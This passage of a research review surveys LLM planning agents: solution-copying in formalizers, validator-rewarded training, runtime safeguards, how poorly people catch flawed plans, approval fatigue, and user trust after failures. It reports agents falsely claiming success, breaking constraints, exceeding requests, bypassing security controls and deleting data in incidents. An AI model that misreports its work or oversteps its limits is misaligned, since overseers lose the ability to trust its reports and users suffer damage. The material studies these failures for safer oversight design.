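Reasoning models introduce another risk because they may copy their own answer into a program that is supposed to compute it. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 translations of scheduling problems, logic puzzles and Blocksworld tasks into PDDL or other code. In 85% of them, the model worked on the solution in its reasoning before writing the program. Most programs still calculated the answer afresh, but 9% of those that ran reused all or part of the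 model's answer. In 19 cases, the program printed a wrong answer from the reasoning, with no search to correct it. Most of the programs that printed a ready-made answer came from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, on one scheduling task.

Amonkar and colleagues largely stopped models from solving problems themselves by replacing names, times and places with placeholders, which the program filled in only when it ran. The models could not solve a problem without seeing its values. They wrote 97% less text working out solutions, with no loss of accuracy. Telling them not to solve the problem themselves reduced that text by only about a fifth.

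### Training with a validator's verdicts

A validator can also improve the model before anyone uses it. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* describes an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and ten domains from the 2023 planning competition. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* reports that the researchers first trained the model to imitate plans from a classical planner. They then had it write three plans for each task, and VAL's report determined the reward:

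| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Valid plan | +1.0 |
| Executable, but misses the goal | +0.1 |
| Unreadable, or another failure | 0.0 |
| An action's precondition fails | −0.1 |

The training method compares each plan's reward with the average for the same task. If three plans earn 1.0, 0.1 and −0.1, the average is 0.33, so the model becomes more likely to write plans like the first and less likely to write plans like the other two. Any valid plan earns the full reward, so the model does not have to copy a particular solution. Oddly, unreadable text scores higher than a readable plan with a failed precondition, although the model does not seem to have exploited this.

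After one round of imitation, 52% of the model's plans were valid. Half a round of training with VAL raised this to 80%, close to the 83% that another version reached after three rounds of imitation alone. With VAL, the researchers didn't need a reference plan for every task, but each round took about five times as long, so the total training time was no shorter.

None of this carried over to new domains. Every version of the model scored zero on 500 tasks from two domains that were not in the training data. Its plans were mostly readable and seldom broke a precondition, but they looped or wandered without approaching the goal. The test covered only a 1.7-billion-parameter model and two domains, so it doesn't show how larger models with more varied training would perform. Still, the result gives a company that plans to train a small model on its own tasks a good reason to retest it whenever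 the rules change.

Validators can also select training examples. In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) added eight agents to an existing system that repairs PDDL with 13 specialised agents. Some agents use a language model to fix syntax or missing facts, while others reorder actions, swap their arguments or cut off a plan once it has reached the goal. A large model normally chooses which agent to call next. The researchers kept only the runs that ended in a plan the validator accepted, and used them to train a small model to make the same choices. It matched the success rate of GPT-5-mini, the model it had learned from, and cut the cost of these decisions from $0.18 to $0.004 per task. But the validator checks plans against PDDL files that the agents have edited, so an accepted plan may still solve the wrong problem.

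### Safeguards on live systems

A plan that passes every earlier check may still go wrong because a folder is missing or a volume is mislabelled. Developers can add safeguards at the point where the agent's requests take effect. The evidence for these safeguards comes mainly from incidents, not from trials that measure how many failures each one stops.

A dry run lists the changes a command would make, without making them. The file-copying program rsync, for example, can list the files it would copy or delete. Dry runs work best on single commands. If a plan creates a folder and then moves files into it, a dry run of the second step will report a missing folder even if the plan is valid, because the first step has not happened yet. The agent has to preview each step just before taking it, or run the whole plan on a copy of the system. The system can also change between the preview and the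 real command. A developer can reduce that risk by attaching a condition to the command, such as "delete this volume only if no environment is using it".

Reading the state back means inspecting the environment after each change and comparing it with what should have happened. In the notation used earlier, if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the new state should be

(*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

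If the observed state differs from the expected state, the agent should stop. Gemini CLI's first command was supposed to create a new folder. Listing the directory before moving any files would have shown that the folder did not exist. But this check protects only the steps that follow it. At PocketOS, a single request deleted the volume, so checking the state afterward would only have confirmed the loss.

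Having ordinary software make the comparison is safer than relying on the agent. The online agents described earlier rarely looked at the state, and some agents in the rebuilt incidents went ahead even after receiving output that showed the danger. Software can compare file sizes or record counts every time and block the next step if they don't match. But it has to compare the right things, because a check that only counted files would have accepted the empty iCloud placeholders as complete copies.

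Reversible operations limit the damage when the other checks fail. An action is reversible if some sequence of actions leads from the new state back to the old one. Developers can often replace an irreversible action with a reversible one, for instance by moving files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them. Database transactions hold a group of changes as provisional until the agent confirms them, so a check can run first and cancel them all if it finds a problem. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions similarly lets somebody cancel a mistaken deletion if they notice it in time.

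The agent must not be able to empty the recycle bin or delete the backups, and somebody has to test that the backups work. Some actions can't be reversed. A company can't take back a leaked password or an email that someone has read, and a refund may not repair the harm from a wrong payment. The system can hold requests for such actions until a person approves them, but this helps only if that person recognises a bad request.

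## Whether people notice an invalid plan

Many agents ask a person to approve a plan or action before it takes effect. This prevents harm only if the person can tell a bad plan from a good one, and in controlled experiments people often couldn't. In a study of 248 people, participants trusted flawed plans about as often as perfect ones. People do better when they know exactly what would make a plan fail, but most approval requests don't include this information.

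### Trusting good and bad plans alike

He and colleagues recruited 347 people online to work on six simulated everyday tasks with their GPT-3.5-turbo assistant. They excluded 99, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 248 in four groups of about 60. Two groups could edit the assistant's plan, and two had to accept it as written. Within each pair, the assistant carried out the plan automatically for one group, while the other group could approve, correct or replace every action. Everyone did all six tasks in random order and earned a small bonus for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

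Three of the initial plans were rated perfect and three flawed, on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants said whether they trusted that each plan could lead to a correct outcome. Calibrated trust in the table is the share of participants who trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one.

| Task | Rating of initial plan | Average rating after editing | Calibrated trust in the plan, across the four groups | Correct results, fully automatic | Correct results, user involved in both stages |
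|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | 2 | 2.3–2.4 | 0.11–0.27 | 0% | 13% |
| Paying a credit card bill | 3 | 2.9 | 0.11–0.21 | 78% | 75% |
| Booking a TV repair | 3 | 2.7–2.9 | 0.03–0.10 | 44% | 52% |
| Setting alarms | 5 | 4.3–4.8 | 0.80–0.97 | 95% | 82% |
| Booking flights | 5 | 4.6–4.8 | 0.82–0.90 | 98% | 90% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | 5 | 4.6–4.7 | 0.75–0.85 | 6% | 22% |

The low scores on the first three tasks mean that most people trusted the flawed plans. The high scores on the other three are not evidence that people recognised good plans, because participants in the two groups that could not edit trusted about 87% of the flawed plans and about 87% of the perfect ones. Average calibrated trust was 0.50, no better than trusting every plan.

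The paper's abstract says that users can easily "mistrust" agents whose plans seem plausible, but in the results, users trusted plans they should have doubted. The plans were neatly numbered and covered most of what the user asked for. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

However, some of the flaws were hard to see. The currency plan put two transactions into one main step, and anyone reading it as ordinary English would think it covered both. The plan failed because the assistant makes only one tool call per main step, so the second transaction never happened. The tutorial had explained this rule, but participants had to remember and apply it.

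The scoring was also harsh on participants who trusted the credit card plan. It was rated 3, but they had good reason to trust it because it led to the correct result in 78% of fully automatic runs. People who trusted the trip plan counted as calibrated because the plan was perfect, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The currency task is the clearest evidence of misplaced trust, because its unedited plan never produced a correct result, yet 80 to 89% of the people who could not edit it trusted it.

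People in a pilot study had rated the three tasks with flawed plans as riskier than the others, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of risk from that of plan quality. The higher risk probably doesn't explain why people trusted the flawed plans, because those who saw more risk in a task tended to trust its plan less.

### What editing and supervision changed

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Editing helped with the currency task, where splitting the faulty step in two would have fixed the plan, but even with editing, only 10 to 13% of the results were correct. Editing also made every perfect plan worse on average. The alarm task succeeded in 89 to 95% of runs without editing and 75 to 82% with it.

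A perfect plan can't be improved, so people who can't tell which plans are flawed will make some of the good ones worse. The gain on the currency task and the loss on the alarm task were about the same size. If other tasks are like these two, letting users edit plans is worthwhile only when flawed plans are roughly as common as perfect ones. That may have been true of GPT-3.5-turbo, but it is less likely to be true of a current model on simple tasks.

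Supervising the agent's actions helped more than editing its plan when the mistake became visible only during execution. On the trip task, participants who could correct actions got the right result in 22 to 23% of runs, compared with 3 to 6% for those who couldn't. More than three quarters of those who could correct actions still let the wrong itinerary or another error through. Across all six tasks, 54% of results were correct with no user involvement and 56% with involvement in both planning and execution. Users who took part in planning reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration. Involvement also lowered users' confidence and did not significantly improve their calibrated trust on any task.

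The quality of the plan mattered more than who supervised it. Runs that followed a plan rated 1 or 2 gave a correct result 1.8% of the time, compared with 59% for plans rated 3 or 4 and 66.7% for those rated 5. The 1.8% largely reflects the currency task, so it is not a general success rate for poor plans. Approving a good plan is not enough, since a third of the runs with plans rated 5 still failed. In about half of those failures the agent filled in a wrong value, such as a date or an amount, and in most of the others it could not produce a valid action. Newer models would probably make fewer of these errors.

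### Judging plans by explicit rules

People seem to be better at judging plans when the rules are few and clear. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed 30 people plans for a robot that uses two grippers to carry balls between rooms. Some plans came from Fast Downward, a classical planner, and were always correct. Others came from GPT-4o, now an old model, and the researchers chose them so that half were correct. Each participant judged two plans from each of four planners and earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones. Participants also rated their trust in the planner from 1 to 7, before and after feedback or another intervention.

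| Planner | Trust before | Trust after | Correct decisions out of 2 | When participants decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical planner | 5.68 | 6.27 | 1.76 | Before feedback |
| GPT-4o | 3.97 | 3.85 | 1.52 | Before feedback |
| GPT-4o with explanation | – | – | 1.76 | After the explanation |
| GPT-4o with refinement | 4.12 | 4.45 | 1.38 | After GPT-4o revised the plan |

Participants trusted the classical planner much more than GPT-4o, even before they learned whether the current plan was correct. They may have noticed errors in GPT-4o's plans, but half of the ratings given before feedback on a plan came from the second task with a planner, after participants had received feedback on the first. The difference therefore partly reflects that earlier feedback. Feedback significantly increased trust in the classical planner, while the small drop for GPT-4o could be due to chance.

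The difference in correct decisions between the classical planner and plain GPT-4o is also a poor measure of how well people spot errors, because someone who accepted every plan would score 2 for the classical planner and 1 for GPT-4o. Participants accepted 88% of the classical planner's plans. If they accepted GPT-4o's correct plans at the same rate, they must have rejected about 64% of its incorrect ones. They would then have done far better than the people in the study by He and colleagues, who mostly trusted flawed plans. But the participants who judged the GPT-4o plans knew that judging the plan was the whole task, and they had simple rules to check it against.

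Explanations significantly raised the number of correct decisions, from 1.52 to 1.76, but they stated whether the plan was correct and, if it was not, which action was impossible or which part of the goal the plan missed. The result suggests that people will mostly use an accurate verdict when they have one, and a validator could provide that verdict. It is not evidence that GPT-4o can explain its own errors, because the researchers produced the explanations by hand. Trust in the planner did not change significantly.

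In the refinement condition, participants chose one of two lines in the plan, and GPT-4o rewrote everything from that line onwards. They judged the revised plan, which could still be wrong. Trust was higher afterwards and decisions were less accurate than with plain GPT-4o, but neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that the chance to revise a plan may make people less critical of it. However, people in this condition also judged a different plan at a different point, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of revising.

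### Where checking breaks down

A person can check an agent's work carefully and still check the wrong thing. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens in *Looks Fine to Me*, a study of 36 people who used a coding agent to write short Python functions. The participants reviewed finished code, not plans, but faced a similar problem. In some tasks, the researchers made the agent produce code with a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

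Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Few of them had simply skipped the review:

- In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the compulsory test.
- In 40, they examined a risk specific to the task.
- In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect.
- In 30, they recognised what the evidence meant.
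- In 26, they then fixed the defect. They fixed two others by less targeted checking or by reading the code.

The largest drop was between the number of people who checked at all and the number who checked something relevant. In one task, code meant to add up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Similarly, someone reviewing the hospital plan described earlier has to know to check whether the isolation bed is clean at the time of the transfer.

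The 39% success rate depends on which defects the researchers chose, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, saw people miss small errors in everyday web tasks. They had 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. When the researchers later asked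 people to judge finished runs, those who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

A visible mistake may make people more careful, but the effect may fade after a single success. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in an obvious failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This evidence is weak because the second group contained only six people and, overall, participants were no better at finding hidden defects after an obvious failure than before one.

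### Approval fatigue

In experiments, people usually make a handful of careful judgements, whereas a working agent may request hundreds of approvals in a session. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading such requests when there are too many. In interviews reported in *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), one developer said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Six of the ten people interviewed skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or simply approved them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the changes or expected to inspect the result.

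*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain secrets. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for accessing the internet and other outside services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, which was not significantly different from 67% of the rest.

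Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types. These are self-reports from a sample that does not represent all developers, so they can't show why the groups differ. They still give reason to doubt that professionals in high-stakes work will automatically review an agent more closely.

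Quick approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to finish the work rather than trust, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions. Approving quickly can also be sensible when an action is harmless or easy to undo, but the same habit could carry over to actions that are harmful and hard to undo.

Problems with user review contributed to the incident in 105 of the 290 file incident reports collected by Zhong and colleagues. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the approval request did not contain enough information for a sound decision. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could do almost anything, and a user who saw only that line could not have known what it would do, however carefully they read it.

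Developers can reduce the number of approval requests by letting the agent act freely inside a sandbox. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that this cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. The sandbox needs the right boundaries, though, and it does not protect files that the agent is allowed to change inside it. Developers can also have the agent ask for approval of the whole plan instead of each action. That gives the user one decision to think about, but evidence from He and colleagues suggests that many users would approve a flawed plan anyway.

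*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to supervise agents that operate a computer. The supervision method affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than how well they corrected those actions. Sending people fewer requests may therefore save them effort and attention without making them much better at recognising a bad step.

### What makes errors easier to spot

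Several research groups have tried to improve how people review plans by building co-planning interfaces, in which a person and an agent work on the plan before the agent acts. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the plan is a list of steps in ordinary language that the user can edit. *Cocoa* (2024) lets users divide the steps between themselves and the agent, and participants in its lab study accepted most of the agent's proposed steps unchanged. Felder and colleagues cite another system, HULA, whose users approved 82% of the coding plans it generated. High approval rates don't prove that users reviewed carelessly, since most of the plans may have been good. Measuring how many errors people catch requires plans with known errors.

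Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran such a test on tasks finished by an agent based on GPT-4o. Twelve people judged whether the agent's answers were correct, with the help of three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. For the aquarium task, one assumption on the list might be that the family does not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. A flowchart can make the agent's steps look sensible without showing such an assumption.

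The comparison is rough because each design came with different tasks. The researchers built a new interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it with 12 people, who found errors faster but were barely more accurate. When they missed an error, they were also 0.85 standard deviations more confident in their wrong answer. An interface can therefore make people overestimate how thoroughly they have checked something.

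Felder and colleagues applied a similar idea to plans that had not yet run. Their system, Waypoint, labels each assumption in a coding plan with the evidence for it, or with what would happen if it were false. It also highlights unusual decisions, hides technical detail until the user asks for it, and lets the user comment on individual lines. In a case from one of their interviews, an agent's plan assumed a connection that a network restriction made impossible. The restriction was documented only deep in another team's wiki, so rereading the plan would not have revealed the unmet precondition.

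Sixteen developers planned one software feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. The models used, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, both have successors. With Waypoint, participants made 20 requests for tests or other evidence, compared with 6 in the ordinary mode. They also made 15 corrections or additions to what the software should do, compared with 7, and fewer requests about the plan's presentation. Reviewing and revising the plan took longer with Waypoint, an average of 18.0 minutes compared with 8.2, and participants did no better on a quiz about the code and the plan. They still reported more trust in Waypoint and more willingness to let the agent carry out its plan.

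The study did not test whether Waypoint stops invalid plans, because the researchers did not plant any errors. Agents later carried out all 32 accepted plans, and every result passed the functional tests, as did the results of 16 attempts made without a plan. The clearest benefit was that agents followed the developers' own requests more often. They followed 31 of the 33 requests that the researchers could trace in the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in the ordinary plans, although the two sets of requests differed.

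Showing the effect of an action is another promising approach. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in each file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. This may be because careful people are more likely to read diffs, but a diff at least gives developers something specific to check.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen a list of the files it created, altered, renamed or deleted. On 112 routine tasks, it required fewer decisions from the user than the usual approval requests and had the same 99% success rate. The researchers also set 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, they mistook the damage for part of the task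 and left it for the user to find in the list.

Users can catch such damage if it contradicts a clear expectation. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment with web pages designed to manipulate visitors, for example into agreeing to something they don't want. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent, mainly because they stopped it as soon as it did something they hadn't expected. But they also paid less attention to parts of the page outside the agent's chosen path. Eight participants said they switched between reading the agent's written plan and watching its live actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

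## What failures do to users' trust

People usually trust an agent less after seeing it fail, at least for a while, but they often keep using it. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of software developers using AI tools rose from 62% to 79%, while the share who trusted the tools' accuracy fell from 43% to 33%. The best evidence that errors lower trust comes from research on factory controllers and from forecasting experiments. Research on LLM agents has mostly relied on counts of complaints or on people's predictions of how they would react, so the effect of an invalid plan on trust is still partly inferred.

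### From one error to less use

The claim that invalid plans erode trust assumes that a user who sees an error will consider the agent less reliable, and will then check more of its work or stop using it. Either way, the user gains less from the agent.

Most of the support for this chain comes from human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines. Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a loop. Operators who distrust an automatic system tend not to use it, so they see little of how it performs and have no reason to trust it more. The problem is worst with automation that takes actions. An operator can watch a warning system without depending on it, but has to let a pump controller run the pump to see how the controller performs. Similarly, a user can read an agent's plan without running it, but often has to run it to find out whether it works.

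The loop can also keep trust too high, because operators monitor a trusted system less and so miss some of its faults.

Trust falls and then recovers after a temporary fault. With a permanent fault, it keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. According to Lee and See, a first-order differential equation describes these changes. In its simplest form, if *T* is current trust and *T*\* is the level that the system's present performance would eventually produce, then

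d*T*/d*t* = (*T*\* − *T*) / *k*.

The constant *k* sets how quickly trust adjusts. After a time *k*, trust has moved 63% of the way to its new level, and after 3*k*, 95%. An equation of this kind accounted for 60 to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation.

A small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large but constant one. This is a concern for LLM agents, which may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. But a fault in one controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently, so users may still trust an agent with other tasks after it mishandles a database.

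### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on how people react to a machine's errors. Algorithm aversion means choosing a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. In the first of the five experiments, 361 people used application data to predict how well business students had done. One group first saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts and the true results. Another made 15 forecasts and saw the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for ten more students.

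The model was better, and relying on it would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for relying on themselves. But people who had seen its forecasts were less likely to choose it. They were also less confident in it, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Forecasts seen beforehand | Confidence in the model | Confidence in own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own | 3.17 | 2.47 |
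| The model's | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

People did not become significantly less confident in themselves after seeing their own errors. The aversion to the model appeared in all four experiments that varied what people saw. It appeared even among people who had watched the model do better than the human, although in one experiment that result could have been due to chance.

Forecasts probably provoke stronger aversion than plans do, because a forecast is nearly always off by a little, so anyone who sees the results sees errors, whereas a valid plan has none. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports later experiments in which the aversion disappeared as the AI's error became smaller. The participants in the 2015 experiments also had to make a single all-or-nothing choice, while someone using an agent can check its plan and correct it.

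*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reached the opposite conclusion, that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. Both findings can be right. In the table above, people who had seen no forecasts were more confident in the model than in themselves, so aversion may be a reaction to seeing errors rather than a general dislike of machines.

### Pushback in 20,574 coding sessions

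The largest study of how users respond to agents' failures in real work is *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026 with tools such as Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. Most of the records don't include the model's name, but all predate the current generation of models.

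The researchers had GPT-5.4 search each session for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass discarded those that the conversation did not support, which left 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. An episode could involve more than one kind of failure:

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
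|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | Kept asking for confirmation after the developer told it not to |
| Misread the request | 27.0% | Built endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Claimed that an upload had succeeded |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Caused tests to fail |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Blamed stored data for an error in one file |
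| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Changed code when asked for an explanation |
| Issued a faulty command | 2.9% | Used the wrong path |

Only some of these failures are invalid plans, since a false report, for example, can follow a plan of any quality.

In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm recorded was the developer's lost effort and trust. Another 8.4% involved system damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%) involved damage that was hard to reverse. However, the study did not measure trust, since it never asked developers how much they trusted the agent before or after. The first category also combines trust with effort, so it would include a developer who typed a correction and thought no worse of the agent. The logs therefore show that failures take up developers' attention, but we can only infer that they reduce trust.

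The severity labels are also the least accurate part of the study. In a random sample of 100 episodes, GPT-5.4's severity rating matched the experts' in only 64. If about 90 of the 100 had the "effort and trust" label, the same share as in the full set, the experts must have disagreed with at least 26 of those labels. The true share could therefore be well below 90.5%.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, but broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of them. These failures may not have become more common. For example, if they go from 20% of 100 episodes to 25% of 60, their number falls from 20 to 15. Even so, developers may come to see them as the agent's main faults.

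### False reports of success

Users probably lose more trust when an agent reports a failure as a success than when it admits the failure, because they rely on the report to decide what to check. Suppose an agent fails at 10 of 100 tasks. If it reports all 10 failures, the user knows which tasks to check. If it reports 5 of them as successes, the user has to check all 95 reported successes to find those 5.

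For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 accounts of agents handling a task in a way the user did not expect. In 10.3% of these accounts, the agent had misreported its actions. One user found that a file the agent claimed to have updated had not changed. The researchers also asked 73 experienced users how they would deal with various failures. The users often said they would check the agent's work by hand if it misrepresented what it had done, but tended to say they would restrict its permissions if it exceeded its authority.

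False reports may also damage trust in an agent's integrity, which *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an agent, distinguishes from trust in its ability. Integrity includes respecting the limits on what the agent may do. Mittal and colleagues cite research in which people often regretted delegating a task when the agent overstepped those limits, even though they rated the result a success. So a good result may not make up for an overstepped limit or a false report. But none of these studies compared trust after a false report with trust after an honest failure, so the size of the difference is unknown.

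### Users who carry on

Mittal and colleagues found that people who had experienced a failure were more willing to delegate afterwards than people who thought it plausible but had never encountered it. The difference was 0.87 points on a five-point scale, and it runs opposite to what would be expected if failures simply eroded trust. Those who had experienced the failure also considered it less serious. The study collected 365 ratings of failure scenarios, 187 of them for failures that participants had personally experienced.

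This result is limited because the study recruited frequent users of agents, which left out anyone who had given up on them after a bad failure. It still shows that many people continue after a failure, and participants described how they did so. One discarded an agent's changes, redid the work by hand, and from then on reviewed every change instead of trusting the agent's summary, but was still somewhat likely to delegate again. Participants were least willing to delegate again after an agent bypassed a security control, averaging 2.14 out of 5.

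Repeated errors seem to be harder to forgive. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) reports interviews with users of AI companions that can also take actions. One user restricted an agent to read-only access after it changed files and broke its own messaging connection. Another eventually lost patience after repeatedly correcting an agent that chose the wrong tools. This fits Lee and See's distinction between temporary and permanent faults.

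### More use, less trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs the best-known survey of developers' attitudes to AI. The figures on use come from its *A look back before we look forward* (2026), and those on trust from Rowe (2025), in *Survey*, and The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025):

| Share of developers | 2024 | 2025 |
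|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 62% | 79% |
| Trust the tools' accuracy | 43% | 33% |
| Distrust the tools' accuracy | 31% | 46% |

Use and trust can therefore move in opposite directions. The 2025 answers about agents were similarly mixed. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*, 87% of developers worried about the accuracy of agents' output, but 70% of those who used agents said they saved time on some tasks.

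Stack Overflow reports a dramatic recovery in 2026, with 87% of respondents having some trust in AI output, compared with 31% the year before. But the 2026 question offered different answers. These are the results from Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), in which 14,304 people answered the question:

| Trust in the output of AI tools or agents | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify it | 48.0% |
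| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |

The 87% includes everyone who trusts AI only for low-risk work or only when they can easily verify its output. Many of them might have answered "distrust" in 2025, so the survey does not show whether trust rose or fell. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the question about AI use also changed and that respondents choose to take part, so they may not represent developers in general.

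In a smaller survey in 2026, Stack Overflow found that 59% of respondents used agents, almost double the share in its last annual survey. Most developers who work with AI still keep it away from the riskiest tasks. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

A simple calculation shows why use can survive a loss of trust. Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand. Checking the agent's plan takes 6 minutes and catches any error, after which the user does the task by hand. Repairing the damage from an unchecked invalid plan takes 60 minutes. If a share *q* of plans is invalid, the average cost per task is

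- 60*q* minutes without checking,
- 6 + 30*q* minutes with checking,
- 30 minutes without the agent.

A user who expects 10% of an agent's plans to be invalid should use them without checking, which saves 24 minutes per task. If that estimate rises to 30%, checking becomes worthwhile, and the user still saves 15 minutes per task if the estimate is right. The user should stop using the agent only if more than 80% of its plans are invalid. Lost trust therefore leads first to more checking. If the true rate is still 10%, the extra checking wastes only three minutes per task.

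Other explanations are possible. New users may be more sceptical than early adopters, which would lower average trust even if nobody changed their mind, and some developers use AI because their employers expect it. Daily users also viewed AI more favourably in 2026 (71%, compared with 62% of all respondents). In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 38% of daily users and 47% of weekly users named lack of trust as a barrier to learning with AI. Experience may build trust, or people who already trust AI may use it more.

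### Repairing trust

Most experiments on repairing trust involve robots or chatbots rather than agents that plan. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people rated their trust in a robot as it worked on construction tasks. The average rose from 65.3 to 76.5 when the robot delivered materials successfully, then dropped to 57.0 when it failed. After the robot apologised and displayed a sad face, trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. In a second task, the apology recovered 38%.

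*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites evidence that apologies, explanations and promises all restore trust less effectively as failures accumulate, and that a broken promise lowers trust more sharply than simpler responses do. An agent that promises never to repeat an error therefore takes a risk, particularly if its next conversation starts without any record of the promise.

Explanations work better when they are specific, according to research cited in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026). *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that chatbot users generally preferred apologies that explained the error, but disagreed on a suitable apology for made-up information. For an invalid plan, a good explanation would identify the failed action and the unmet precondition. A validator can often supply both. The model's own explanation is less dependable because it may be as inaccurate as the report that misled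 the user.

Correcting the error seems to work better than talking about it. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people talk to a friendly chatbot that made a false claim about health. Then the chatbot itself, an "expert" chatbot, or a web page corrected the claim. All three corrections were about equally effective at changing people's beliefs. On a seven-point scale, people rated the first chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.59 if it had corrected itself, 4.79 if the expert had, and 4.76 if the web page had. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoided damage to the chatbot's credibility. But participants rated the chatbot only at the end, so the experiment shows only that its credibility was higher after self-correction than after the other corrections. They also cite a robot study in which evidence of real improvement raised trust above its starting level.

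*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* also reports that robots that corrected their mistakes without asking permission regained more trust than those that waited for approval. This finding is awkward for agents with access to live data, because an agent that has just deleted the wrong files should not start another unapproved operation to win back its user's confidence. It could correct the plan straight away, then ask before carrying it out.

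Tang and colleagues found that agents corrected themselves in only 3% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, while developers had to push back in 91%. The 3% figure probably understates self-correction, because the study counted only failures that developers had complained about and would have missed any error an agent fixed before anyone objected.

### When trust should fall

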